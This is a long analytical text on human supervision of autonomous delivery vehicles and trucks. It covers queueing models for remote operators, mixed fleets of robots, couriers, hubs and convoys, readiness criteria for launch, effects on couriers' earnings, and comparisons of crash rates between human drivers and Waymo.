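When there are more requests than workers, someone or something has to decide which to answer first. In the Erlang C model, changing the order doesn't change the average wait unless the choice depends on how long each request will take. But it can keep a robot in a crosswalk from waiting behind one in a quiet parking lot.

In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained software to choose among robots as the operator would. Each participant first managed four simulated robots in a video game, switching freely between them. Whenever a participant chose a robot, the software treated the choice as evidence that that robot needed help more than the other three. It learned to score each robot's situation, with higher scores for robots the person was more likely to choose. With 12 robots, too many to follow at once, the software then switched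 the person to the robot with the highest score.

Twelve people tried this, and their robots did significantly better than when the participants made the choices themselves. In an earlier pilot, the software only highlighted the robot it recommended, which tended to confuse people. The study is small and its robots only had to cross three rooms full of hazards, so it doesn't show that the method would work on a sidewalk. The software also copies its teacher, including any tendency to overlook a certain kind of danger.

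*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the problem to several people and a fleet that learns from their help. At each step, the software gives every robot a priority score and assigns free workers to the robots with the highest scores. A worker stays with a robot for a minimum time to prevent constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a worker is free.

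Their preferred version gives priority for human help to robots that are already stuck, then to those that are uncertain what to do, then to those at risk of getting stuck. They compared it with four alternatives on 100 simulated robots. It achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives, though the tasks were ones such as walking and turning a cube in a robotic hand.

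A delivery company would need to change the priorities. Early in training, the software leaves stuck robots idle so that people can spend their time teaching, which is harmless in a simulation but not on a public sidewalk. The score should also reflect harm to others, so that a van blocking an ambulance gets help before one that is only late.

### When a person drives every mile

A remote driver can attend to only one moving vehicle at a time, so a company saves labor only while vehicles are standing still. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) estimated this saving in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*. They simulated a day of truck traffic in and around the Dutch province of South Holland, assuming that remote drivers operate 1 percent of the trucks. When a truck is ready to leave, it joins a queue for the next free driver, who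 needs up to three minutes to take over. Drivers must rest for 45 minutes after 4.5 hours of driving.

An average tour lasted 7.4 hours, of which 3.7 were driving, so 0.5 drivers per truck would be enough if the trips fitted together perfectly. In the simulation, 0.6 drivers per truck were enough to avoid delays. With 0.5, trucks waited four to ten minutes on average, but over 90 percent of tours still finished within the normal time. With 0.3 drivers per truck in a nine-hour shift, trucks that had to queue waited 85 minutes on average.

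When the center ran for 24 hours, 0.3 drivers per truck kept average waits to between four and 12 minutes. This ratio looks much better than it is because it counts every truck used during the day, and most tours take less than a third of the day. Madadi and colleagues also left out the costs of remote-driving equipment and late deliveries. They didn't account for the work truck drivers do besides driving, such as unloading, which reduces the saving if someone still has to do it.

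Even 0.6 drivers per truck is only 1.7 trucks per driver, compared with 20 robots per assistant in the example with five workers. Better scheduling can't remove most of this difference, because each truck needs a person for half of its tour, while each robot needs one for only two minutes an hour.

### Vehicles that can't wait

Erlang C assumes that a request can wait its turn. If a vehicle needs someone within seconds, a request that finds every worker busy has already failed. The right formula is then Erlang's loss formula, also called Erlang B:

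share of requests that nobody can take = (aᶜ ÷ c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021), an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this formula to automated vehicles merging onto a highway among human drivers. Software checks whether the merging vehicle and one already on the highway could both reach the merge point within the next few seconds if they accelerated as hard as possible. If so, a remote supervisor immediately drives the whole merge, which takes 15 to 60 seconds on average.

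One study found that the vehicles' behavior can matter more than the number of supervisors. When 30 percent of vehicles were automated, and those on the highway shared their plans and made room for merging ones, a team of supervisors could cover 99.9999 percent of the risky merges, compared with just over 90 percent without this cooperation. With cooperation, the number of supervisors needed even tended to fall as automated vehicles became more common.

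These results come from mathematics, not road tests. They assume single-lane roads, free-flowing traffic and supervisors who drive as well as an attentive person in the vehicle. The last assumption is optimistic, given how long people take to understand an unfamiliar scene.

A simpler estimate in the paper has the same flaw as the fan-out formula. If an 18-minute highway trip includes one merge that takes a supervisor a minute, one person could in theory cover 18 vehicles. Hickert and colleagues state that this requires merges to follow one another without gaps. If merges arrive at random, the workload is a = 1, and a single supervisor would miss half of them according to the loss formula.

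The fleet of 100 delivery robots needs more workers if its requests are urgent. If the robots can all stop and wait safely, five workers give an average wait of 24 seconds, which may be acceptable. If every request is urgent, the same five workers would miss 14 percent of them, or almost 200 of the 1,400 requests received in a 14-hour day. Eleven workers would still miss one about every day and a half. Sixteen would miss about one every five years, but each would be busy only a fifth of the time, which makes it harder to stay alert.

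## Ways to combine supervised and unsupervised vehicles in one delivery operation

Most delivery companies need a mix of supervised and unsupervised driving. A robot may cope with quiet streets but not with one busy crossing, and a truck may be ready for the highway before it is ready for a customer's yard. The company can divide the work between people and machines by place, leg of the journey, convoy, order, or how much evidence it has about a route. In each case, people and vehicles have to meet somewhere, and much of the cost and risk arises there.

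### A zone where vehicles drive alone

The company draws a line on the map. Inside it, vehicles drive unsupervised. Outside it, a person drives or watches them.

By early 2026, the American automated-truck developer Kodiak AI had 20 driverless trucks working for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil fields in West Texas, but Kodiak had not yet started driverless highway service (Kodiak AI, 2026). The company scores its readiness separately for each kind of work, and in November 2025 it put industrial sites at 100 percent and long-haul trucking at 78 percent. Separate scores make sense, because thousands of hours on oil-field roads are weak evidence of how well a truck merges on an interstate.

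A parcel van usually has to drive in and out of the zone where it can work alone, because the depot is rarely inside it. If a courier drives a loaded van for 20 minutes to the edge of the zone, the van works alone for three hours, and someone then drives it back for 20 minutes, each van needs a driver for 40 of every 220 minutes. A courier who always takes a full van out and brings an empty one back could in theory keep five vans going, but the company saves nothing if the courier waits at the edge instead.

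The weakness of this arrangement is that weather can close the zone where the vans drive themselves. If fog takes 20 vans out of their operating domain at noon, all 20 need a driver at once or have to wait. The company can do without those 20 drivers only if its customers can accept late parcels on foggy days.

### Driverless trucks between hubs

In a transfer-hub network, a human driver collects a trailer from the customer and leaves it at a hub near the highway. A driverless truck pulls it to a second hub, and another human driver takes it to its destination.

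*Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues, 2023) estimated what this would save Ryder, a large American logistics company. The study used 6,842 full truckloads from four weeks in October 2019 and placed 100 hubs at existing truck stops. An optimization model then assigned each load either to the hubs or to a direct trip by an ordinary truck. The table shows the result with 100 driverless trucks that each cost 25 percent less per kilometer than an ordinary one.

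| | Current system | With hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Loads sent through hubs | 0 | 4,828 |
| Loads carried directly | 6,842 | 2,014 |
| Total distance | 5.32 million km | 4.63 million km |
| Distance driven by people | 5.32 million km | 2.03 million km |
| Cost, in kilometers of ordinary trucking | 5.32 million | 3.98 million |

The cost falls by 25.2 percent. About half of this saving comes from driving less, and the rest from a lower cost per kilometer. A human driver has to go home after a delivery, and on these orders the trailer goes home empty. A driverless truck can pick up its next load from wherever it is, so it drives empty for only 29 percent of its distance, compared with 50 percent in the current system. The saving ranges from 20 to 37 percent under other assumptions about the number and cost of driverless trucks, but trucks beyond the first 100 add little to it.

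These figures probably overstate what a typical carrier would save. The data contain only orders for which Ryder had found no return load, and a carrier that already fills most of its return trips has less to gain. The model also assumes a local driver is always available. It counts only distance, so it has no separate cost for running the hubs or recovering a stranded truck.

Human drivers cover about 181 km in the "first and last mile" of each load that goes through the hubs, counting both ends and some empty driving. A company that adopts this model would therefore still need many drivers, though they would work closer to home.

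Each load also changes trucks twice. Lee and colleagues allow half an hour for each loading or unloading, and a late local driver can hold up a truck that could otherwise run all night. Some companies avoid extra stops by using existing facilities. Kodiak hauls freight over 435 miles between the Dallas and Laredo terminals of the carrier Charger, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026). Others skip the hubs. Volvo trucks with an automated driving system from the company Waabi now haul freight directly to third-party facilities in Texas, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026). Direct delivery removes the trailer swaps, but the system has to handle local streets and unfamiliar yards, which the hub model leaves to people.

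### Vans that release robots

A van can also carry sidewalk robots into a neighborhood and release them there. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) describes a 2022 model in which the truck delivers large or delicate packages while its robots deliver small ones. This combination reduced costs significantly compared with a truck alone or with arrangements in which the truck and the robots don't deliver during the same tour.

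Whether the robot saves the courier time depends on how long the courier spends handling it. Suppose a customer lives 600 meters from the van. At 1.5 meters per second, the robot needs a little over 13 minutes for the round trip, during which a courier who takes four minutes per parcel can deliver three others. But the robot has saved only one four-minute stop, so if the courier spends three minutes loading it and lifting it back into the van, the gain is one minute. The arrangement works better if the robot carries several parcels, boards the van by itself, or takes a stop that would be unusually slow on foot.

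When a courier and a robot have to meet, the meeting is the weak point of the operation. If the robot gets stuck, the courier has to wait for it, go and find it, or drive on and leave it for someone else.

Robots can also resupply couriers instead of delivering to customers. The same paper describes a 2021 proposal in which robots carry parcels between the depot and couriers on their rounds, so the couriers don't have to return for more. If a robot is late, it delays the courier and every remaining delivery on the round.

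### Handing over at the building entrance

In apartment blocks, the slow part of a delivery often begins at the front door. In 2021, Baemin's parent company placed three indoor robots, called Dilly Tower, in a Seoul complex with 293 resident customers. Kim reported in *Baedal Minjok Launches Apartment Robot Delivery Service* that the rider puts the order into a robot on the ground floor and enters the customer's phone number. The robot then opens the entrance door by radio, calls the elevator, travels to the apartment and phones the customer.

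In an earlier trial at the company's headquarters, such robots cut delivery times by 5 to 16 minutes. The company expected riders to earn more because they could make more deliveries, but it gave no measurements of their earnings. An increase is plausible, since a rider who needs 25 minutes per order completes 2.4 an hour, and saving five minutes would raise this to three, or 25 percent more income at the same fee. However, the company could later reduce the fee.

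This division works only if there are enough robots at mealtimes. With three robots, 12 orders an hour and ten-minute robot trips, all the robots are out about a fifth of the time. A rider who arrives then has to wait for a robot or take the order upstairs, and the platform should decide in advance which of these it pays for.

### Convoys led by a person

A convoy, or platoon, lets automated vehicles cross an area where they are not allowed to drive alone. A person drives the first vehicle, and the others follow it closely using automated driving and a wireless link.

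Scherr, Neumann Saavedra and colleagues (2019), in *Service network design with mixed autonomous fleets*, applied this to parcel delivery. In their model, Level 4 vehicles drive alone in suitable zones and follow manually driven vehicles in convoys everywhere else. The model calculates how many vehicles of each kind to buy and where to send them. They found cost savings, but the best way to use convoys depended on the roads, the demand and the mix of vehicles. A later version, by Scherr, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic discretization discovery for the service network design problem*, plans trips from distribution centers on the edge of a city to small depots in its center. It has to divide time into very short intervals because vehicles can form a convoy only if they are in the same place at the same time.

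*Platform-based Platooning to Connect Two Autonomous Vehicle Areas* (Pourmohammad-Zia, Schulte and Negenborn, 2020) models a small case in which 35 containers travel about 40 km each day from the Port of Rotterdam to an industrial area. Automated vehicles can operate at both ends but not on the road between them. Forming a convoy costs as much as the labor of three truck drivers, and a convoy may have up to four followers. The table shows the number of vehicles of each kind in the model's solution.

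| Assumption | Automated vehicles | Ordinary trucks | Convoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case, up to four followers | 32 | 3 | 8 |
| Convoy costs 25 percent more | 24 | 11 | 6 |
| Convoy costs 50 percent more | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Up to three followers | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| Up to two followers | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Up to five followers | 35 | 0 | 7 |

In the basic case, eight convoy leaders and three truck drivers replace 35 truck drivers, but the total cost falls by less than 10 percent compared with using only trucks. The saving disappears if a rule limits convoys to two followers or if the cost of a convoy rises by 50 percent. The researchers assumed these prices, so the result mainly shows that a company should first check how many followers the law allows. Pourmohammad-Zia, Negenborn and Schulte (2025), in *Collaborative platooning and routing for mixed fleets*, extend the model to electric vehicles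 that need battery swaps and report significant reductions in cost and emissions.

The Chinese company Pony.ai runs truck convoys between Beijing and Tianjin. The initial rules required a safety operator in every truck, with plans to remove them gradually from the following trucks, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai granted to conduct autonomous truck platoon testing in Beijing*. Xinhua's *Chinese firm launches expressway unmanned truck platoon self-driving testing* (2025) reports that Pony.ai received permission to test with unmanned following trucks in January 2025, by which time its automated trucks had carried nearly 500 standard containers of real freight. By April 2026 the company held convoy permits for two expressways, with a safety operator in the lead truck and nobody in the following trucks, according to its announcement *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*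 (2026).

In *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup* (2025), Pony.ai projects from trials that a convoy of one human-driven truck and four driverless followers will cut freight costs per kilometer by 29 percent compared with traditional freight. The new trucks are electric, so part of the saving may come from cheaper energy, and a company that already has electric trucks would probably save less.

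In the Rotterdam model, every automated vehicle has to rejoin its original convoy for the trip back, so one customer who unloads slowly delays up to three other vehicles and a paid driver. A convoy can reduce how much the followers must understand about the road, but they still need to handle sudden hazards without help. For example, if a car cuts in between the third and fourth trucks, the fourth has to brake by itself.

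### Sharing orders between robots and riders

In the arrangements described so far, robots and people work on different parts of a trip. A company can also assign a whole order to either a robot or a person.

Kim Byung-oh, Baemin's robotics head, told 전 that he expects riders to keep the faster, premium deliveries. Robots would take orders in bad weather and the ones riders dislike, which Korean riders call *ttongkol*, roughly "crap calls". He thinks orders go unassigned because there are too few riders for the demand, and that robots would make the supply steadier. According to 변, Baemin also wants to use robots in places riders find hard to enter, such as high-rise apartments.

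Rain may keep riders at home, but it can also dirty a robot's camera, and snow can hide a curb. In the same interview, Kim Byung-oh said that his team was still improving the software so that the robots could drive reliably in bad weather. Baemin's division of work between riders and robots works only when the weather is bad enough to deter riders but still within the robots' operating domain.

Customers' willingness to use the service also matters. Kim Byung-oh said that having to come down to the ground floor deterred some customers. Even free delivery did not attract users as quickly as the company wanted. Almost 60 percent of those who use the service collect their order within a minute, so the wait at the door is usually short.

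Orders also affect each other. *Joint Infrastructure Planning and Order Assignment for On-Demand Food-Delivery Services* (2025) models a platform that divides meals between drones and human couriers, who may carry two orders at once if the orders have similar origins and destinations. If the platform gives one of the two to a drone, the courier still makes the same trip for the other, so the drone saves very little of the courier's time. A comparison of average costs would miss this.

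### Removing supervision in stages

A company can start a route with a person on board and remove the person once it has enough evidence. This helps only if the company decides beforehand what counts as enough. Otherwise, it can easily end up removing the person to meet a launch date or because money is short.

Two American truck developers have published part of their criteria. Autonomous Vehicle International explains the three measures that PlusAI uses: safety case readiness, the percentage of miles that the trucks drive autonomously, and the percentage of trips without help from a remote operator. Safety case readiness is progress toward completing the engineering evidence for a safe launch. Before it launches commercially, PlusAI requires 100 percent safety case readiness and more than 90 percent of trips without remote help. The figures below come from PlusAI (2025) and PlusAI (2026).

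| Period | Safety case readiness | Autonomous miles | Trips without remote help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 75% | 97% | 69% |
| First half of 2025 | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Second half of 2025 | 90.1% | 99.2% | 79% |
| First half of 2026 | 93.4% | 99.8% | 85.2% |

Safety case readiness rose by 3.3 points in the latest half-year. At that pace it would reach 100 percent around mid-2027, although the last items may well be the hardest.

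Kodiak AI (2026) defines its readiness score as the percentage of claims and evidence in its safety case that are "materially complete". The score for long-haul driving rose from 78 percent in November 2025 to 93 percent at the end of August 2026 and 99 percent on October 30. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that Kodiak's first highway route with nobody in the cab will carry IKEA freight between the Dallas and Houston areas, and that the launch depends on completing the safety case. The route had not launched by December 1, when Fisher (2026) published *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*.

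The score measures how much of the company's list of claims is complete, so 99 percent does not mean that the truck is 99 percent safe. The missing 1 percent might be paperwork or a test that the brakes keep failing. The company also writes the list and decides when each claim is complete, so the score is only as reliable as the list. Publishing the score is still useful because outsiders can see whether a company launches before reaching its own target.

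PlusAI's 90 percent target for trips without remote help is mostly about cost, since a Level 4 truck has to be safe even when nobody answers its request. The percentage depends on trip length. If requests occur at random and 90 percent of 200-mile trips need no help, about 81 percent of 400-mile trips will need none. Requests per mile or per hour are therefore better for comparing routes.

Clean runs, in which the safety observer never takes control, are a more intuitive criterion, but it takes many of them to establish much. By September 2026, Kodiak's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). If the observer really needed to take control on 3 percent of runs, a truck would still complete 100 clean runs in a row about one time in 20. So 100 clean runs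 can't rule out a 3 percent rate with much confidence, and that rate would be far too high for a heavy truck on a highway. Developers therefore add simulations, tests with deliberate failures and engineering analysis.

A delivery company releasing its own robots from supervision could set simpler criteria for each route, such as the number of clean trips, the longest wait for remote help and a successful test of how the robot handles a lost connection. It should also decide which events, such as new roadworks, a software update or a serious incident, would return a route to supervised driving until the company has checked it again. Returning to supervision is much easier while the company still employs some supervisors.

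### A rule for choosing between a courier and a robot

When an order could go either way, the dispatcher has to compare a courier's fairly certain cost with a robot's uncertain one. The robot's trip is cheaper, but it sometimes ends with a person going out to fetch the robot and finish the delivery. A simple rule is to send the robot if:

cost of robot trip + (chance of rescue × price of rescue) < cost of courier

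Suppose, for illustration, that a delivery costs $7 by courier and $3 by robot, including any remote help, and that rescuing a robot costs $25. If p is the chance that a trip needs a rescue, the robot costs 3 + 25p dollars on average, which is less than $7 when p is below 4 ÷ 25, or 16 percent. The average is $4.25 at a 5 percent chance of rescue and $8 at 20 percent.

The dispatcher should apply the rule to each order rather than to the fleet's average. A fleet that needs rescue on 5 percent of trips may need it on 1 percent of trips to one street and 30 percent of trips to another. The courier's cost also varies. If riders want $12 in heavy rain, the robot is cheaper up to a 36 percent chance of rescue, which gives some economic support to Baemin's plan for bad weather. But if a courier is already going to the same building and a second order adds only $2, the courier is cheaper even if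 the robot never fails.

The chance of rescue is hard to estimate on a new route. If a robot completes its first 20 trips to a street without rescue, the true chance could still be as high as 14 percent per trip, by the same reasoning as for the 100 truck runs. A company might run some trips at a loss at first to collect data. It could also use an estimate from similar streets.

The rule leaves out harm to other people. A stuck robot that blocks a wheelchair user causes that person serious difficulty but adds little to the company's costs. The company should therefore exclude trips that are unsafe or likely to block others before it compares prices.

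### Adding delay and spare couriers

Robots are slow. At 1.5 meters per second, a robot needs about 28 minutes to travel 2.5 km, and a scooter averaging 20 km/h needs less than eight. A rescue adds a further delay. If each minute of delay costs v dollars in refunds and lost customers, the robot arrives d minutes later than a courier would, and a rescue adds another D minutes, then the robot wins if:

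p < (courier − robot − v × d) ÷ (rescue + v × D)

The table uses the same three prices and assumes that a rescue adds 40 minutes.

| Order, 2.5 km away | Cost of a minute's delay | Robot arrives | Robot wins if the chance of rescue is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay ignored | $0 | – | 16% |
| Groceries | $0.05 | 20 minutes later | 11% |
| Hot meal | $0.10 | 20 minutes later | 7% |
| Hot meal, next courier free in 30 minutes | $0.10 | 10 minutes earlier | 17% |
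| Urgent order | $0.20 | 20 minutes later | Never |

The delay matters as much as the rescues here. It may be one reason Baemin began with groceries and expects riders to keep the premium deliveries. But when every courier is busy, a slow robot that can leave immediately may still arrive first.

The company also needs couriers on standby for rescues. If robots take 100 orders an hour, 5 percent of them need rescue, and each rescue takes half an hour, rescues keep 2.5 couriers busy on average. With five couriers on standby, about 13 percent of rescues have to wait for a free one. If the $25 cost of a rescue covers only the time spent on it, the company also has to pay for an average of 2.5 idle couriers. At $20 an hour each, they add 50 cents to every robot order and lower the break-even chance of a rescue from 16 to 14 percent.

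The effect is larger for a small service. With ten robot orders an hour, one courier on standby is idle three-quarters of the time, which adds $1.50 to the cost of each order. The break-even chance falls to 10 percent, before counting any delay. The company could instead have its ordinary couriers interrupt their rounds, but then other customers would wait longer.

In a snowstorm, the chance that a robot needs rescue might rise from 5 to 20 percent across the fleet. The robots already on the street would then need about ten couriers for rescues instead of 2.5. The rule would also start sending new orders to the same pool of couriers, because 20 percent is above the limit. A dispatcher can allow for this by raising the price of rescue in the formula as spare couriers run out. At $50 per rescue, the break-even chance is 8 percent, so the company would begin holding back robots before the storm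 peaked.

### Who is responsible during a handover

In every arrangement described here, a vehicle or its load passes from one party to another at some point, and a problem can easily be missed because each party expects the other to catch it. A courier may send off a van believing that the software checks whether the rear door is closed, when the software's designers expected the courier to check. At a transfer hub, the local driver may assume that someone else inspects the trailer's brakes before the highway leg.

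Contracts can also leave gaps in responsibility. The carrier DTL Transport has agreed to put Kodiak's system in 75 trucks. DTL will own and operate the trucks and pay Kodiak a fee per mile. Its first driverless routes will run from Dallas to El Paso and to Atlanta, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. If one of these trucks stops at night halfway to Atlanta, the two companies need to have agreed beforehand who answers the police, who collects the truck and who pays for spoiled produce.

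A sensible practice is to keep the vehicle stopped until the receiving party explicitly accepts it, for instance by pressing a button after a short checklist. The previous party stays responsible until then. This adds about a minute to each handover, but it leaves a record of who had the vehicle when something went wrong. It doesn't work for takeovers while the vehicle is moving, which is a good reason to design mixed operations so that handovers happen while it is stopped.

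### Staff who switch between two roles

In a mixed fleet, remote staff may need to provide constant monitoring for some vehicles and only answers to requests from others. The person who answers requests is often idle, but having them also monitor a supervised vehicle is risky because its safety depends on their constant attention. If they spend two minutes helping an unsupervised robot, a supervised van traveling at 20 km/h covers almost 670 meters with nobody watching it.

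Switching roles between shifts is less dangerous but could still cause mistakes. Someone who has spent a week answering requests has learned to expect a vehicle to stop and request help when it has a problem. The next week, they may have to supervise a test vehicle that doesn't do this reliably. The screen should make it obvious which kind of vehicle is on it, and a route that goes back to supervised driving should move to a different desk.

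Sharing staff between fleets is safer if they do the same job in each. Pony.ai's new driverless light truck will share remote assistance, service centers and ground support with its robotaxis, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*. The larger pool of remote assistants should shorten waits for help, provided they also learn how a truck differs from a robotaxi, such as in its size and load.

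### People left with the hardest trips

Kim Byung-oh told 전 that his company did not build robots to take riders' jobs and that he doesn't think they can replace riders. He may be right about the number of jobs, but the trips left for riders may get worse. The dispatch rule sends robots on trips where they are unlikely to need rescue, mostly short, flat, simple ones. Riders often like those trips because they can do many in an hour.

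Suppose half of a rider's orders take 15 minutes and half take 30, and each pays $7. The rider completes 2.67 orders an hour and earns $18.67. If robots take all the quick orders, the rider completes two an hour and earns $14, which is 25 percent less at the same fee. The fee would have to rise to $9.33 to keep the rider's income the same. If robots instead took all the slow orders, as Baemin's plan suggests for unpopular ones, the rider would earn $28 an hour, as long as there were enough quick orders.

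Which of these happens depends on how the company sets courier fees. With a flat fee, the dispatch rule assigns the same courier cost to slow and quick orders, so it leaves the slow ones to couriers. If the fee reflects the expected time, slow orders cost more to send by courier, and the rule gives more of them to robots. Couriers also dislike some orders for reasons that don't affect robots, such as a long wait at the store.

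Where riders earn a bonus in the rain, it is because few people want to work then. Robots that make up for the shortage of riders in bad weather would probably also shrink that bonus, even if they took only orders that riders had refused. Baemin has published no figures on riders' earnings before and after the robots arrived, so there is no good evidence yet on whether its riders have gained or lost.

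The evidence on truck drivers comes from models. In the Ryder case, people drive 62 percent fewer miles, and most of their remaining driving is collection and delivery near the hubs. That could suit drivers who want to sleep at home. Madadi and colleagues similarly think remote driving could ease driver shortages in the Netherlands and Belgium by removing long periods away from home. Neither study estimates wages. Many American carriers pay by the mile, so a local driver who covers fewer miles and spends more time waiting at loading docks could earn less unless the pay system also changes.

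A company that gives every easy trip to robots also takes away the orders that new couriers normally start with and that give experienced couriers some relief between difficult ones. It could instead keep some easy trips for people, especially trainees, and treat the extra cost as part of keeping the couriers it needs for rescues.

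## How often people and automated systems crash

The federal survey behind the claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes was careful, but it did not measure causes. Supporters of driving automation often repeat the claim, which suggests that replacing drivers could prevent nearly all crashes.

### Where the 94 percent comes from

From July 2005 to December 2007, NHTSA sent investigators to the scenes of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) covers 5,470 of these crashes, a sample that represents about 2.2 million nationwide. The investigators normally chose one "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, a vehicle in 2 percent, and the road or weather in 2 percent. The critical reason was unknown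 in the rest.

The critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain. If a driver with worn tires takes a wet curve with no warning sign too fast, an investigator might record "too fast for the curve" as the critical reason. The crash would then count toward the 94 percent, although better tires or a sign might also have prevented it. NHTSA cautions that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and doesn't assign fault.

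The investigators also looked at vehicles mainly from the outside, so they could easily miss internal defects. A member of the public nevertheless cited the figures to Maine's legislature as an argument against vehicle safety inspections. The figures are particularly poor evidence for that argument because the survey was worst at detecting vehicle defects.

Among the crashes assigned to drivers, 41 percent involved recognition errors, such as inattention or not looking properly. Another 33 percent involved bad decisions, such as speeding or misjudging a gap, and 11 percent involved poor control of the vehicle. A further 7 percent involved what NHTSA calls "non-performance errors", most often falling asleep. The survey can't show how many crashes would remain without human drivers, because software doesn't fall asleep but can still fail to recognize something or misjudge a gap.

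In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used the same survey to estimate how many crashes would be prevented if every vehicle drove itself. It assumed that the vehicles would avoid only crashes due purely to perception errors and crashes with an incapacitated driver. These account for 24 and 10 percent of crashes, according to AASHTO Journal's *Study*, so about a third of crashes would be prevented.

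Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an industry group, objected that automated vehicles would also obey the law. It counted 72 percent of the crashes as avoidable when speeding and other violations were included, Fudzilla reported. The two estimates are compatible because IIHS's figure of one third applies to vehicles that see better than people but otherwise drive like them, while the 72 percent applies to vehicles that also break fewer traffic laws. Which estimate is closer depends on how companies design their vehicles to behave, and crash records now provide some evidence.

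### What a fair comparison needs

A company can make its vehicles look much safer or more dangerous than people by choosing the wrong human rate.

A fair comparison of crash rates counts crashes of the same severity. Driverless vehicle companies have to report many minor bumps. Among the collisions Waymo reported that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41 percent changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about such a collision. Injuries and airbag deployments are easier to compare because the records for both driverless vehicles and human drivers usually include them.

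NHTSA estimates that about 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. If 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from the records, the true number is 47 percent higher than the recorded number (1 / 0.68 = 1.47).

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. The resulting rate for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a misleading benchmark in both cities.

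A driverless fleet's crash rate counts the fleet's own crashed vehicles, so the human rate it is compared with must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. For every million miles Americans drove in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes, involving 3.3 vehicles.

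The fleet also needs to have driven far enough, which is the hardest condition to meet for deaths.

### Why 275 million miles without a death

Americans have had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless fleet is no worse, one can ask how far it would have to drive without a death before luck became an unlikely explanation. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of having none in m miles is:

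chance of no deaths = e^(−r × m)

For 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 percent when r is the human rate. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives:

m = ln(20) ÷ r = 3.00 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

The RAND Corporation made this figure well known in 2016. The fleet would need about 435 million miles to pass the same test if it had one death, and about 578 million if it had two.

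The test is also hard for a good fleet to pass. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so its chance of having none would be only 22 percent. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous.

A delivery company with 100 vans that each drive 100 miles a day would need 75 years to cover 275 million miles. It could test the vans' safety much faster by counting injury crashes. If human drivers on its roads have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the average in Waymo's comparison, about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash would be enough, and the vans would cover that in 80 days. If they were as safe as Waymo's cars, they would have about a 59 percent chance of driving that far without one on the first attempt.

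Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles in the zero-death test, but the test doesn't fit Waymo's record because one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo doesn't yet publish a comparison for deaths alone because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. It points to simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Those results are encouraging, but they depend on Waymo's own simulator.

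### Waymo's record through June 2026

The newest comparison covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges reflect chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not uncertainty in the human rate, so the real uncertainty is larger.

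| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo includes a crash in the first row only after it obtains a police report confirming the severity, so the count of three could rise. If it rose to six, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

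The result for all injuries depends more on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, people would be expected to have 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74 percent. In its September announcement, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The direction of the result seems clear, but 841 is an estimate, not a minimum, and without the correction it would be 513.

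Waymo's reduction in crashes with any injury, compared with human drivers, also varies by city, from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco. Most of this variation comes from the human crash rate, which varies more than threefold across the five cities, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles.

The type of crash matters more:

| Injury crashes by type | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
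|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% |

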